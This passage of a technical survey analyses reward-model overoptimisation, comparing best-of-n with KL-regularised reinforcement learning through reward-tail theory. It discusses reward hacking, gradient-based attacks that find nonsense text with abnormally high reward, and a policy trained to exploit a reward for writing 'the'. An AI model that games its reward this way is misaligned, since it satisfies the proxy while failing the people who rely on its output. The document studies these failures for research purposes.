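Fitting separate tails to correct and incorrect responses also lets us forecast accuracy under tilting. Thresholding at t multiplies the odds that a response is correct by S_c(t)/S_w(t), the ratio of the two groups' tail functions. Tilting multiplies them by M_c(λ)/M_w(λ), the ratio of the groups' MGFs. Suppose p = 1/2, correct scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. At a KL of 3 nats, best-of-54 is correct about 78% of the time and the tilt 76%. At 10 nats, best-of-60,000 is correct about 68% of the time and the tilt about 60%. Accuracy eventually falls under both methods because the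 highest scores increasingly belong to incorrect responses, but it falls further under tilting because tilting moves more probability to very high scores.

In this example, n* is about 270,000, but the accuracy of best-of-n peaks at an n of around 80 and has fallen to about 62% by n = 270,000. Yano and colleagues note that n* marks where the two maxima meet and isn't the exact optimum, but it can be very far from the optimum.

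### How well the two-tail forecasts match real scores

Yano and colleagues compared predicted and observed accuracy curves only on synthetic data. They drew correct and incorrect scores from normal distributions, with p between 0.05 and 0.5, and simulated best-of-n. All four patterns appeared where the theory predicts them, the predicted scaling curves matched the simulated ones, and n* was close to the best n in the case they plotted. The simulated scores follow the distribution that the theory assumes, so these results test the mathematics but not whether real reward models behave this way.

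Their real data consist of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, scored by six reward models. For Pythia-12B's responses to MATH problems, they fitted standard distributions to all the scores of each problem's correct responses, and separately to those of its incorrect responses, and ran a goodness-of-fit test. With a Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B, a normal distribution passed for correct responses on 41% of problems, but for incorrect responses on only 9%. A skewed normal distribution passed on 56% and 41%, respectively. Because the fits cover the whole distribution, a failure may be due to a poor fit in the body rather than the tail, and a pass is little evidence of a good fit to the few highest scores, which determine best-of-n results.

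The standard deviations have the same weakness, because a group of scores can have a large standard deviation and still have a short upper tail. For most of the reward models, incorrect responses have a lower mean score but a larger variance than correct ones, which the authors take as a sign of frequent reward hacking. But most of the score distributions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are skewed to the left, so very low scores account for much of the variance.

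The crossover is also extremely sensitive to these estimates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, the published means and variances give an n* of about 20 with the reward model RAMO, but one far larger than any feasible sample size with Skywork's Llama-based reward model.

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 responses, the rule fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as that of the correct responses. It stops sampling if the other distribution has the larger standard deviation and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of responses drawn so far.

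On the problems that showed reward hacking with the Qwen3-8B-based model, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n fell from 15.7% at n = 32 to 4.9% at n = 8,192. With the stopping rule it fell to 8.6%, so the rule prevented about a third of the loss. Over all problems, ordinary best-of-n improved from 33.5% to 39.5%, and the stopping rule reached almost the same accuracy with 28% fewer samples. The rule therefore saves computation, but it often misses the point where accuracy starts to fall.

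The curves are also weaker evidence about large n than they appear. Each simulated run draws from the same 10,000 responses, so at n = 8,192 the highest-scoring response in the pool appears in 56% of runs if a response can be drawn twice, and in 82% if it can't. The last point on the curve therefore depends heavily on one response per problem. In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues tabulate, the means and variances satisfy both conditions for accuracy to fall eventually. Yet average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 for the four reward models in their main table of stopping results. The decline may begin at a larger n, or the variances may be a poor guide to the upper tails.

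### What a successful forecast supports

The check on the published averages supports using a normal tail to forecast best-of-N results, averaged over prompts, up to N = 512 for the policies and reward models in those experiments. Best-of-512 has a KL of 5.2 nats, so the same evidence supports forecasts for tilting only up to that KL at most, just as a sample of n can't represent a tilt beyond log n nats.

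Even at the KL of best-of-512, about 5.2 nats, tilting depends on scores that best-of-512 rarely reaches. For normal rewards, about 15% of tilted responses at this KL score above the level that one in 100,000 base-policy responses exceeds, compared with 0.5% of best-of-512 winners. A forecast for tilting therefore also has to assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the tested range. In the earlier example with a rare second bump, every forecast check up to best-of-512 would succeed, although 27% of tilted responses at the same KL would come from that bump.

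## Experiments that search for or create extreme rewards

Researchers have searched directly for text that a reward model scores highly, to find responses too rare to appear in any sample. They have also altered reward functions so that extreme scores are common enough to affect training.

### The KL cost of a single extreme output

Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with a high reward under Starling 7B-alpha. They ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets around a chatbot's safety training, for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for ordinary outputs from Llama 7B-chat.

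To judge whether this outlier could matter, they consider a policy that copies the base policy most of the time and returns the outlier with probability α. If the outlier's reward is r and the base policy's mean is m, the mean reward rises by α(r − m). If the base policy gives the outlier a probability q that is much smaller than α, then

KL ≈ α · log(α/q) = α(log α − log q).

Llama's log-probability for the best sequence was −1,339.70. Using this sequence 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats and raises the mean reward by 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026. (The paper prints a wrong sign in each formula. The reward formula as printed gives 0.019, but the paper's stated gain of 0.02571 fits only a base reward of −0.3329.) If the reward were normally distributed, thresholding with the same KL divergence would raise its mean by 4.9 standard deviations.

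The tilt gives the outlier a probability of at most q · exp((r − m)/β), because M(λ) is never smaller than exp(λm). This probability is negligible unless r − m is close to or above β · log(1/q). Starling's best sequence meets that condition only if β is about 0.002 or less. At β = 0.1, the sequence would have to score about 134 points above the average.

The figure of 1,340 nats is the KL divergence needed to reproduce one exact sequence. It overstates the KL needed for a high score if many similar sequences score equally well. An ordinary response of 133 tokens has a log-probability of around −270 if each token contributes 2 nats, yet a policy that writes ordinary responses has no KL from the base policy. Suppose that ten unusual tokens, each with a log-probability of −10, are enough to produce the high score, and that the other 123 can be any ordinary text. Such responses have a total base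 probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and using them 1% of the time requires less than one nat of KL. A developer should therefore check how many of an outlier's tokens the score depends on before dismissing the outlier as requiring too much KL.

### What a failed search can rule out

If a search finds a response with reward r and base probability q, then I(t) is at most −log q for every t below r. A search can therefore prove that a tail is heavier than it looked. If it finds nothing, it proves nothing about I(t), because a better sequence may exist that it missed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁵⁹⁹ sequences of 133 tokens. (Kwa and colleagues give a figure of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, which would fit longer sequences.)

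The search may have stopped well short of the best sequence. Starling's scores on Llama's outputs were roughly normal. If that normal tail continued, a score that Llama's outputs reach or exceed with probability e^−1,340 would lie about 52 standard deviations above the mean. The best sequence the search found scored 2.57 points above the mean, which is 52 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 0.05. Unless Starling's scores vary that little, either the search missed much better sequences or the tail becomes far lighter than normal.

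The search and the sampling also both missed the wide range of responses between them, such as fluent text with a few odd features, which are probably the most relevant to a training run with a KL of 10 to 100 nats. The 16,000 sampled texts reach a negative log tail probability of at most 9.7 nats. The best sequence from the search has a log-probability of about −10.1 per token, nearly as low as for tokens picked uniformly at random.

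A search aimed at this gap would maximise r + β log q instead of r alone. Since log M(λ) ≥ λt − I(t) for every t, even an incomplete search could show that a sample had badly underestimated M(λ).

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about the same research, reports that the highest rewards found in two reward models, with about 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, were below 100. The post treats this as consistent with light tails. But a maximum reward is hard to interpret without knowing β and the probability of the responses that reach it. For example, if rewards are standard normal and β = 0.1, a separate group of responses that each score only 15 and have a total base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would take half of the tilted probability.

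### A successful attack on another reward model

Zhang and colleagues describe a different search, a 2026 attack by another group, which did find nonsensical text with abnormally high reward. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B in the same setting against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, all at β = 1, and evaluated the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training.

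Under the KL penalty, the reward being optimised kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the evaluator's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both tended to rise together and then level off. The upper tail of the rewards was also heavier under KL, where the empirical MGF grew faster than a normal distribution's. The Rényi penalties reduced this difference, order 4 more than order 2.

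The MGF comparison doesn't show that the rewards are heavy-tailed in the sense used here, because a reward with only two values can give the same result. Suppose 5% of responses exploit a flaw and all get the same high reward, while the rest all get the same low reward. After standardisation, the MGF at λ = 1 is 4.7, compared with 1.6 for a standard normal. The measurement also uses the rewards of policies under attack training, but whether a tilt exists depends on the rewards of the base policy.

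The attack is more informative because, in Li and colleagues' samples of 5,000, a normal curve fitted the top fifth of this reward model's scores very well. A reward model whose tail looks normal in a sample of this size can therefore still have serious flaws elsewhere. However, the attack doesn't present responses to the reward model in their usual form, so an ordinary training run might never encounter these flaws.

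### Rewarding a policy for writing "the"

Kwa and colleagues also deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to a reward. They trained the language model Pythia 1B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as true quality, and the proxy reward was that score plus an error term based on the number of "the" tokens in the response. The training software automatically adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL of 0.5.

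Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text, though with more "the" tokens than usual. Later, its completions contained very many of them, and the proxy reward exceeded 10⁹. The 256-token limit on responses bounded the error, but the bound was far too high to prevent this.

The base policy would almost never write a response made up mostly of "the", so a training run would not sample one at the start. Training can still move towards such responses in small steps, because responses with slightly more "the" tokens already score higher. There is no such series of steps to the rare second bump in the earlier theoretical example. A run that samples tens of thousands of responses would almost certainly miss it unless the responses leading up to it also scored well. Whether training reaches an extreme reward therefore depends on the scores of the responses between ordinary text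 and that extreme, which the tail function doesn't describe.

In the theoretical form of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy behaves normally on nearly every request but very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened. If a response full of "the" has a KL cost of 100 nats, a policy with a KL of 0.5 could write one at most about once in 190 responses. The evidence is example completions and the reward level, so the model may have written such text often, and the automatic adjustment may have failed to hold the KL near its target. Kwa and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

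*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that a policy that very rarely produces extreme outputs could be hard to distinguish from the base policy by reading what it writes. A reader objected in the comments that such large rewards would be obvious outliers during training, and the post's wording was changed from "impossible" to "difficult". The objection seems right for current training methods, because a developer who logged the highest reward in each batch would immediately notice a value of 10⁹.

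### Raising rewards to a power

The "the" experiment changed which responses score highest, so it would have affected best-of-n as well. Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment that changed the size of the rewards but kept their order. They replaced each reward r with

sign(r) · |r|^κ,

where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. At κ = 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. If the original rewards are normal, any of the three larger powers makes them heavy-tailed, so the tilt has no solution at any β.

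Best-of-n would choose the same response at every power, so any difference in results between powers must come from how reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards.

Zhang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B policy for up to 1,500 steps of GRPO, with four completions per prompt. A 0.5B reward model provided the proxy reward, and a 1.7B Skywork model, trained on much more data, was used to estimate true quality. They kept β at 1 and compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Every ten steps, they tested the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

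With the KL penalty and larger powers, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. The gap between the two scores became clearer as the power increased. With the Rényi penalties, the evaluator's score typically rose and then levelled off at every power. Zhang and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards dominated the updates under KL, which only lightly penalises large changes in the probability of rare responses.

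This is good evidence that the scale of a reward can make reinforcement learning fail even when best-of-n would be unaffected, but weaker evidence that the upper tail was responsible. To show that the transformation produces heavy tails, the paper reports the empirical MGF at −0.4, which is the average of exp(−0.4r) and depends mainly on the lowest rewards. For the KL run, the MGF was 1.80 for the original rewards and 5.77 million after raising them to the eighth power. The slope of the log MGF at the same point was −1.47 for the original rewards.

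The MGF and slope for the original rewards match those of a sample in which every reward equals −1.47, so nearly all the original rewards must have been negative and close together. The eighth-power transformation spreads out the worst of such rewards and compresses the best, turning −1.7 into −70 but −1.2 into only −4.3. It therefore lengthened the lower tail of the original sample. It would lengthen the upper tail only once training had produced scores above 1.

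The comparison between penalties is also uneven, because for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL and never decreases as the order rises. At β = 1, the Rényi runs therefore had a stronger penalty than the KL run, which may be why they were more stable. KL runs with a larger β would test this. The horizontal positions of the curves are also uncertain, because the divergence estimates used only 16 prompts.

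Raising rewards to a higher power also makes them much larger overall. If the original rewards are standard normal, their eighth powers have a standard deviation of about 1,400. In the usual KL-regularised objective, multiplying the original rewards by 1,400 would also greatly weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, without making the tail heavier. A run with these rescaled rewards would help separate the effects of size and shape, but the result would also depend on how GRPO normalises rewards.

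### What GRPO does to extreme scores

Standard GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward for responses to the same prompt, then dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation works like a step size that adapts to each prompt.

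In a group of four responses, an advantage can't exceed √3, or about 1.73, however large the reward. The table shows the effect of the eighth power on one such group.

| Original score | Score to the power 8 | Advantage, original | Advantage, power 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 256 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.000003 | −1.06 | −0.58 |

The best response's advantage hardly changes, but training no longer distinguishes between the other three and now discourages the second-best response about as strongly as the worst. If the score furthest from zero is negative, the worst response gets an advantage of about −1.73 and the others get about 0.58 each, so the policy learns almost nothing about how the better responses differ.

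If Zhang and colleagues used this standard normalisation, a single huge reward could not dominate an update by its size. Part of the collapse might instead come from losing information about the middle of the group. Powers of 6, 8 and 10 give almost identical advantages for this group, so most of the effect should appear between 1 and 6. Training at powers of 2 and 3 would show how quickly the effect appears as the power increases.

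Normalisation also changes the policy that training settles on. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse this effect with GRPO's usual penalty but ignore its limit on the size of each update. For large groups, dividing by σ, the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy, has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by σ. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy concentrates on responses with similar rewards. With groups of two, only the order of the two rewards matters, so raising them to a power would have no effect.

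They also find that GRPO's usual penalty acts at the end of training like KL(π₀‖π), with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual KL. For large groups, a policy at which training can settle multiplies the base probability of each response it keeps by

1 / (1 − (r − m)/(βσ)),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards under the final policy. This isn't the exponential factor of a tilt, so an accurate estimate of M(λ) wouldn't predict where GRPO ends up.

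The reversed penalty discourages outliers much less, because it depends mainly on how much probability a policy takes away from the base policy's ordinary responses and hardly at all on where that probability goes. Under it, using Starling's best sequence 1% of the time would incur a penalty of about 0.01 nats instead of 13.35. Vojnovic and Yun show that when a question has two possible answers and groups are large, the better-scoring answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 1 this bound is one half, however rare the answer was under the base policy, provided its probability wasn't zero.

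Zhang and colleagues compared penalties they chose themselves, so the result about the reversed penalty may not apply to their runs, though the effect of normalisation probably does.

### Adding noise, and the missing best-of-n results

Zhang and colleagues also made rewards heavy-tailed by adding random noise. They drew the noise from a Weibull distribution, whose tail falls like exp(−t^k) up to scale, and subtracted its mean. The shape k was between 0.2 and 0.5, and the scale was the estimated standard error of the reward. At k = 0.2, the distribution's mean is 750 times its median, so after centring, most responses lose a similar amount of reward and a few gain a very large amount.

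In these runs, the evaluator's score again rose and levelled off, and it increased steadily with the proxy reward. But the runs used only Rényi penalties, of orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the noise experiment can't support the claim in the paper's main text that KL was unstable under both constructions.

The noise may also leave the exact tilt unchanged. If a response gets fresh noise each time the reward model scores it, the KL-regularised objective depends only on its average reward, and the noise averages to zero. Noisier updates make training less reliable but don't change its target. Fresh noise can still change best-of-n, which would often pick a response only because its noise was large. Raising rewards to a power has the opposite effect, changing the tilt but not best-of-n. If each response instead keeps the same noise every time it is scored, the noise becomes part of the reward and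 affects both the tilt and best-of-n.

Neither experiment includes best-of-n results, although adding them would take little extra compute. Sampling a thousand responses from the starting policy for each of the 128 held-out prompts, and scoring them with both reward models, would be enough to estimate the evaluator's score for best-of-n at values of n up to a few hundred. The power experiment would need only one best-of-n curve, because the curve is the same for every κ. Comparing it with the KL runs would show whether the two methods give similar evaluator scores on the original rewards and at which power they begin to differ. The comparison would still be limited to one small policy and would use a second reward model in place of human judgement.

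## Controlled comparisons of best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

At equal KL, a heavier tail usually increases the tilt's lead over best-of-n in mean proxy reward. Yet Yang and colleagues note that in practice best-of-n often does better than policies trained with reinforcement learning. A heavy tail can explain this result only if it also makes training go wrong. We therefore need to know what else could have made the two methods' results differ before we compare any experiment with a measured tail.

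### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Later comparisons mostly follow the design of Gao and colleagues. Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

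Writing d for √KL, they found that the gain in average gold score fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

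Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they doubt that it holds there. Their doubt is justified, because for a light-tailed reward with standard deviation σ, the gain at small KL can't exceed about √2·σ·d. A heavy-tailed reward would allow an infinite slope, but the formula isn't evidence of one, since they chose it only because it fitted better at larger KL than the alternatives they tried. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits win rates from methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

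Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to reach the point where the score declined. Gao and colleagues point out that the KL of an unpenalised PPO run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL can also grow quadratically when the policy is optimal throughout. If each step raised the tilt strength λ by the same amount, a normally distributed reward would give a KL of λ²σ²/2. PPO was inefficient because the reward rose so little for the KL it used, not because its KL grew quadratically.

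### What the shortfall reveals about the trained policy

No policy has a higher mean proxy reward than the tilt at equal KL, so a PPO policy with a lower mean than best-of-n at the same KL isn't the tilt. The identity from the theory section gives the KL divergence between a trained policy and the tilt with the same mean reward. Suppose a prompt's rewards are normally distributed under the base policy, and a trained policy has a mean reward two standard deviations higher at a KL of 20 nats. The tilt with the same mean has a KL of 2 nats, so the trained policy is 18 nats from the tilt.

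Training can easily add several nats of KL without increasing the reward. If training makes every response open with a phrase that the base policy uses once in a thousand responses, the KL rises by 6.9 nats, the same as for best-of-2,700, even if the phrase has no effect on the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues mention changes of this kind and conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

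Nearly all their runs also had a KL coefficient of zero. The optimal policy for that objective returns the highest-scoring response every time, so it isn't a tilt with finite λ. PPO limits how far each update can move from a recent policy, but this doesn't pull the policy back towards the original one. Adding a penalty for KL from the original policy raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which suggests that the penalty reduced the amount of wasted KL. The gold score at a given KL didn't measurably improve, so for true quality the penalty worked like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

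The relation between proxy and gold scores is another reason to doubt that the trained policies were close to a tilt. Best-of-n and tilting reweight responses only by proxy score, so for a given prompt, responses with the same proxy score have the same average gold score under both. Suppose this average follows a parabola, rising with the proxy score to a maximum and then falling. With a normal tail, tilting spreads proxy scores more widely than best-of-n does, so fewer of them lie near the maximum, and the tilt's average gold score should peak lower. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning peaked higher than best-of-n, so either PPO changed its responses in ways that the proxy score doesn't capture, or it divided its KL differently among prompts.

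### Comparing the two without training a policy

Both policies can be calculated from the same pool of responses, so comparing them requires no training. Aouad and colleagues did this with their pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, reweighting each pool to estimate the tilt.

Their √log M curve for the peak gold reward, where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, fitted the two methods almost equally well. With the largest proxy, it explained 97.2% of the variance for best-of-n and 97.0% for the tilt. They also trained the smallest proxy on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and the curve then explained 95.1% of the variance for best-of-n and 94.7% for the tilt.

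This is good evidence that the same law describes both methods, but weaker evidence that they agree at equal KL. Two methods can follow √log M equally well and still have different gains. Each peak is the best result over a range of n or λ, so the two peaks may occur at different KLs. The pools also limit the comparison to 9.0 nats.

Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four prompts, chosen without looking at the rewards. All four distributions were left-skewed, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A left skew usually goes with a short upper tail, so the plots give no reason to expect a large gap between best-of-n and tilting here. However, they show gold rewards, and whether the two methods agree depends on the proxy's tail.

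Soft best-of-n, the sampling scheme from the first section, also approximates a tilt without training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n with n draws loses at most a fraction (w − 1)/(w − 1 + n) of the tilt's mean reward, where w is the largest factor by which the tilt raises any response's probability. With w = 20 and 1,000 draws, the loss is under 2%. A developer can therefore compare a trained policy with a close approximation of the policy's target, as long as that target is a mild tilt.

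### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute to use because it generates n responses for every request, so several groups have trained a policy to produce the winning response directly. Their experiments also test how well training reaches its target. The target is best-of-n itself, so if the policy doesn't match it, the cause can't be the difference between best-of-n's thresholding and KL-regularised reinforcement learning's tilting.

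Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, build on the log u reward from the theory section, for which best-of-n is the exact optimum (u is the fraction of base-policy responses that score lower). They compared three ways of approaching this target on a summarisation task, with a T5 language model and n = 8:

- Fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-8, which is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This minimises the KL of best-of-n from the trained policy, or forward KL.
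- A policy-gradient method, which minimises the KL of the trained policy from best-of-n, or backward KL.
- An equal mixture of the two objectives.

The mixture reduced both divergences and raised the average of log u about as much as the policy gradient did. Fine-tuning on the winners raised that average less.

A simple calculation suggests why. A policy could behave like best-of-8 on 90% of requests and like the base policy on the rest. Its forward KL would be only about 0.05 nats, because every response that best-of-8 would give is still nearly as likely as under best-of-8. Its backward KL would be about 0.34 nats, because it sometimes gives responses that best-of-8 would almost never return. Fine-tuning on winners therefore puts little pressure on a policy to stop giving poor responses.

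Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also found that fine-tuning on best-of-n winners improved only marginally on the base policy, although the objective has the right optimum given unlimited data. Their method also uses the worst of the n responses and trains the policy to widen the gap in probability between best and worst. With n = 8 on a dialogue dataset, it achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods for a given change in response length. This comparison holds the change in length fixed, not KL, so it doesn't establish which method is better at equal KL. Hsu and colleagues mention a related method by Amini and colleagues that minimises the KL between the trained policy and best-of-n.

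For large n, imitation is difficult because few samples fall in the tail. Sessa and colleagues estimated u from 16 responses per prompt, which is usually too few to distinguish a response in the top 1% from one in the top 0.1%, since both usually beat all 16. They get around this by repeating best-of-2. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 policy is a best-of-4 response, so ten rounds give best-of-1,024. Each round's target has a KL of only 0.19 nats from the previous policy, but the final target is 5.9 nats from the original policy.

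Sessa and colleagues report that, on Google's Gemma models, this iterative approach gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than standard reinforcement learning. An exact tilt would have matched or beaten any imitation of best-of-n on that trade-off, so if their KL estimates are accurate, the standard runs must have ended some way short of the exact tilt.

### Mean reward and win rate give different winners

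Many comparisons report a win rate, the probability that a response from the optimised policy beats one from the base policy, instead of a mean reward. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Gui and colleagues prove that the highest possible win rate at a given KL comes from multiplying each response's base-policy probability by exp(cu) and renormalising, where c is a constant and u is the response's reward quantile under the base policy. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of this optimum at every n. The largest gap is at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%.

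These figures depend only on ranks, so they hold for any continuous tail. The ordinary tilt depends on the tail, and it is optimal for mean reward, not for win rate. The table compares the tilt with best-of-8 at the same KL of 1.20 nats, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward tail | Gain in mean reward, best-of-8 | Gain in mean reward, tilt | Win rate, best-of-8 | Win rate, tilt |
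|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.42 | 1.55 | 88.9% | 86.4% |
| Exponential | 1.72 | 2.44 | 88.9% | 77.5% |

A perfectly trained policy would therefore lose to best-of-n on win rate, and by more when the tail is heavier. With a heavy tail, a policy can reach any mean reward at almost no KL and still have a win rate barely above 50%. So best-of-n can beat reinforcement learning on win rate under the same reward model even when training hasn't failed.

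Theorists studying over-optimisation at inference time have also disagreed about which measure to use. Huang and colleagues judged policies by expected true reward and found best-of-n suboptimal. They proposed a more cautious rule that regularises with the χ² divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more than KL does. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) respond by judging policies by win rate. They prove that best-of-n is optimal if the developer tunes n and if the proxy and the true reward rarely disagree about which of two base-policy responses is better. They also report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the cautious rule in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

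Tuning n is essential. Suppose one response in a thousand is terrible but gets a top proxy score. The proxy then ranks only about 0.2% of pairs incorrectly, but best-of-1,000 returns a terrible response 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block propose a modified best-of-n whose guaranteed performance doesn't decline as n grows.

### Runs that stop before they reach the tilt

How close a run gets to its tilt depends on β and on how long it lasts. Consider an idealised training method that at every step multiplies the probability of each response by

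exp(η · [r − β log(π/π₀)])

and then normalises. Here η is the step size and π the current policy. If π is a tilt of strength λ, the next policy is a tilt of strength λ + η(1 − βλ). Starting from λ = 0, the strength after s steps is

λ = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^s)/β.

λ approaches 1/β but takes about 3/(ηβ) steps to get 95% of the way there. Early in the run, λ is close to ηs regardless of β.

Values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 are common. The table applies the formula to normal rewards with standard deviation 1, a step size of 0.01 and 300 steps. The step size and number of steps are made up, but they don't affect the tilt's values.

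| KL coefficient β | Mean reward of the tilt | KL of the tilt (nats) | KL after 300 steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 3.9 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 | 4.2 |

At β = 0.1, the tilt has a mean reward of ten standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 10²³ draws. Nobody can check from samples whether a reward tail stays normal that far out, and a training run is unlikely to reach that mean reward. The last three runs end at nearly the same KL although their targets are hundreds of nats apart. For such runs, the KL that the policy will reach is a more useful input to a tail forecast than β. The tilt's KL also depends on the scale of the rewards, and with a standard deviation of 0.3 it is only 4.5 nats at β = 0.1.

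In this idealised case, every policy the run passes through is a tilt, so a larger β only makes the run stop earlier on the same path. That would explain why the penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments acted like early stopping for the gold score. It wouldn't explain why the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which again suggests that their unpenalised runs did not follow this path.

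Changing the training algorithm may not improve the trade-off between reward and KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each next token, on summarisation and dialogue datasets. Varying the KL coefficient gave very similar trade-offs for the two algorithms, and the remaining differences looked mostly like noise. Both algorithms could be near the tilt, or both could be using more KL than their reward requires, to a similar extent.

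A developer could tell these apart using data already available from the training run. For a tilt, log(π/π₀) = λr − log M(λ), so plotting the log-ratio against reward for one prompt gives a straight line with slope λ. If the points lie on a line with a slope below 1/β, the run stopped early. If they scatter widely around a line, the policy has changed in ways unrelated to the reward.

### Errors in measuring the KL

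Most comparisons calculate KL differently for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, uses the standard formula for best-of-n and calculates PPO's KL separately. When the base policy often repeats responses, the formula makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is, so this error can't account for best-of-n's lead over reinforcement learning.

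The usual estimate of a trained policy's KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from that policy. This works well if the log-ratio varies moderately. For a normal reward and a tilt with a KL of 5.9 nats, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.4, so 500 responses give a standard error of 0.15 nats. The estimate is unreliable when a few responses contribute most of the KL. The earlier policy that returned Starling's highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time had a KL of 13.35 nats, but a sample of 100 responses would miss that sequence 37% of the time and give an estimate of −0.01 nats. A policy that exploits a heavy reward tail gets its extra reward from such rare responses, so the estimate is least reliable for these policies.

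Gui and colleagues also note that a policy trained with a penalty on estimated KL may learn to exploit errors in the estimate, whereas best-of-n doesn't use one. They found that policies could differ greatly in response length without the estimated KL reflecting it. Two policies at equal KL can therefore look very different to a reader, even when the KL is correct.

### How each method divides its KL among prompts

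Unlike best-of-n, a tilt with one β for all prompts has a larger KL on prompts where scores vary more. Published curves usually plot average reward against average KL, and on such a plot the shared β has an advantage unrelated to the reward tail.

Suppose rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. For a prompt with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean reward by λσ² at a KL of λ²σ²/2. Averaged over prompts, the gain is 5λ and the KL is 2.5λ², so an average KL of K nats gives a gain of √(10K). Choosing λ separately for each prompt so that every prompt has a KL of K gives an average gain of 2√(2K). The shared β gives an 11.8% larger gain at every K.

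This is the advantage over a tilt with equal KL on every prompt. Best-of-n also falls slightly short of that tilt, so its total shortfall is larger. At the KL of best-of-1,000, the average gains are:

| Method | KL when σ = 1 | KL when σ = 3 | Average gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.48 |
| Tilt with equal KL on every prompt | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.88 |
| Tilt with one shared β | 1.2 | 10.6 | 7.69 |

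The shared β therefore yields about 19% more reward than best-of-n, but only about 6 percentage points of that come from the different shapes of the two policies on a single prompt. Attributing the whole 19% to the reward tail would make the tail seem heavier than normal.

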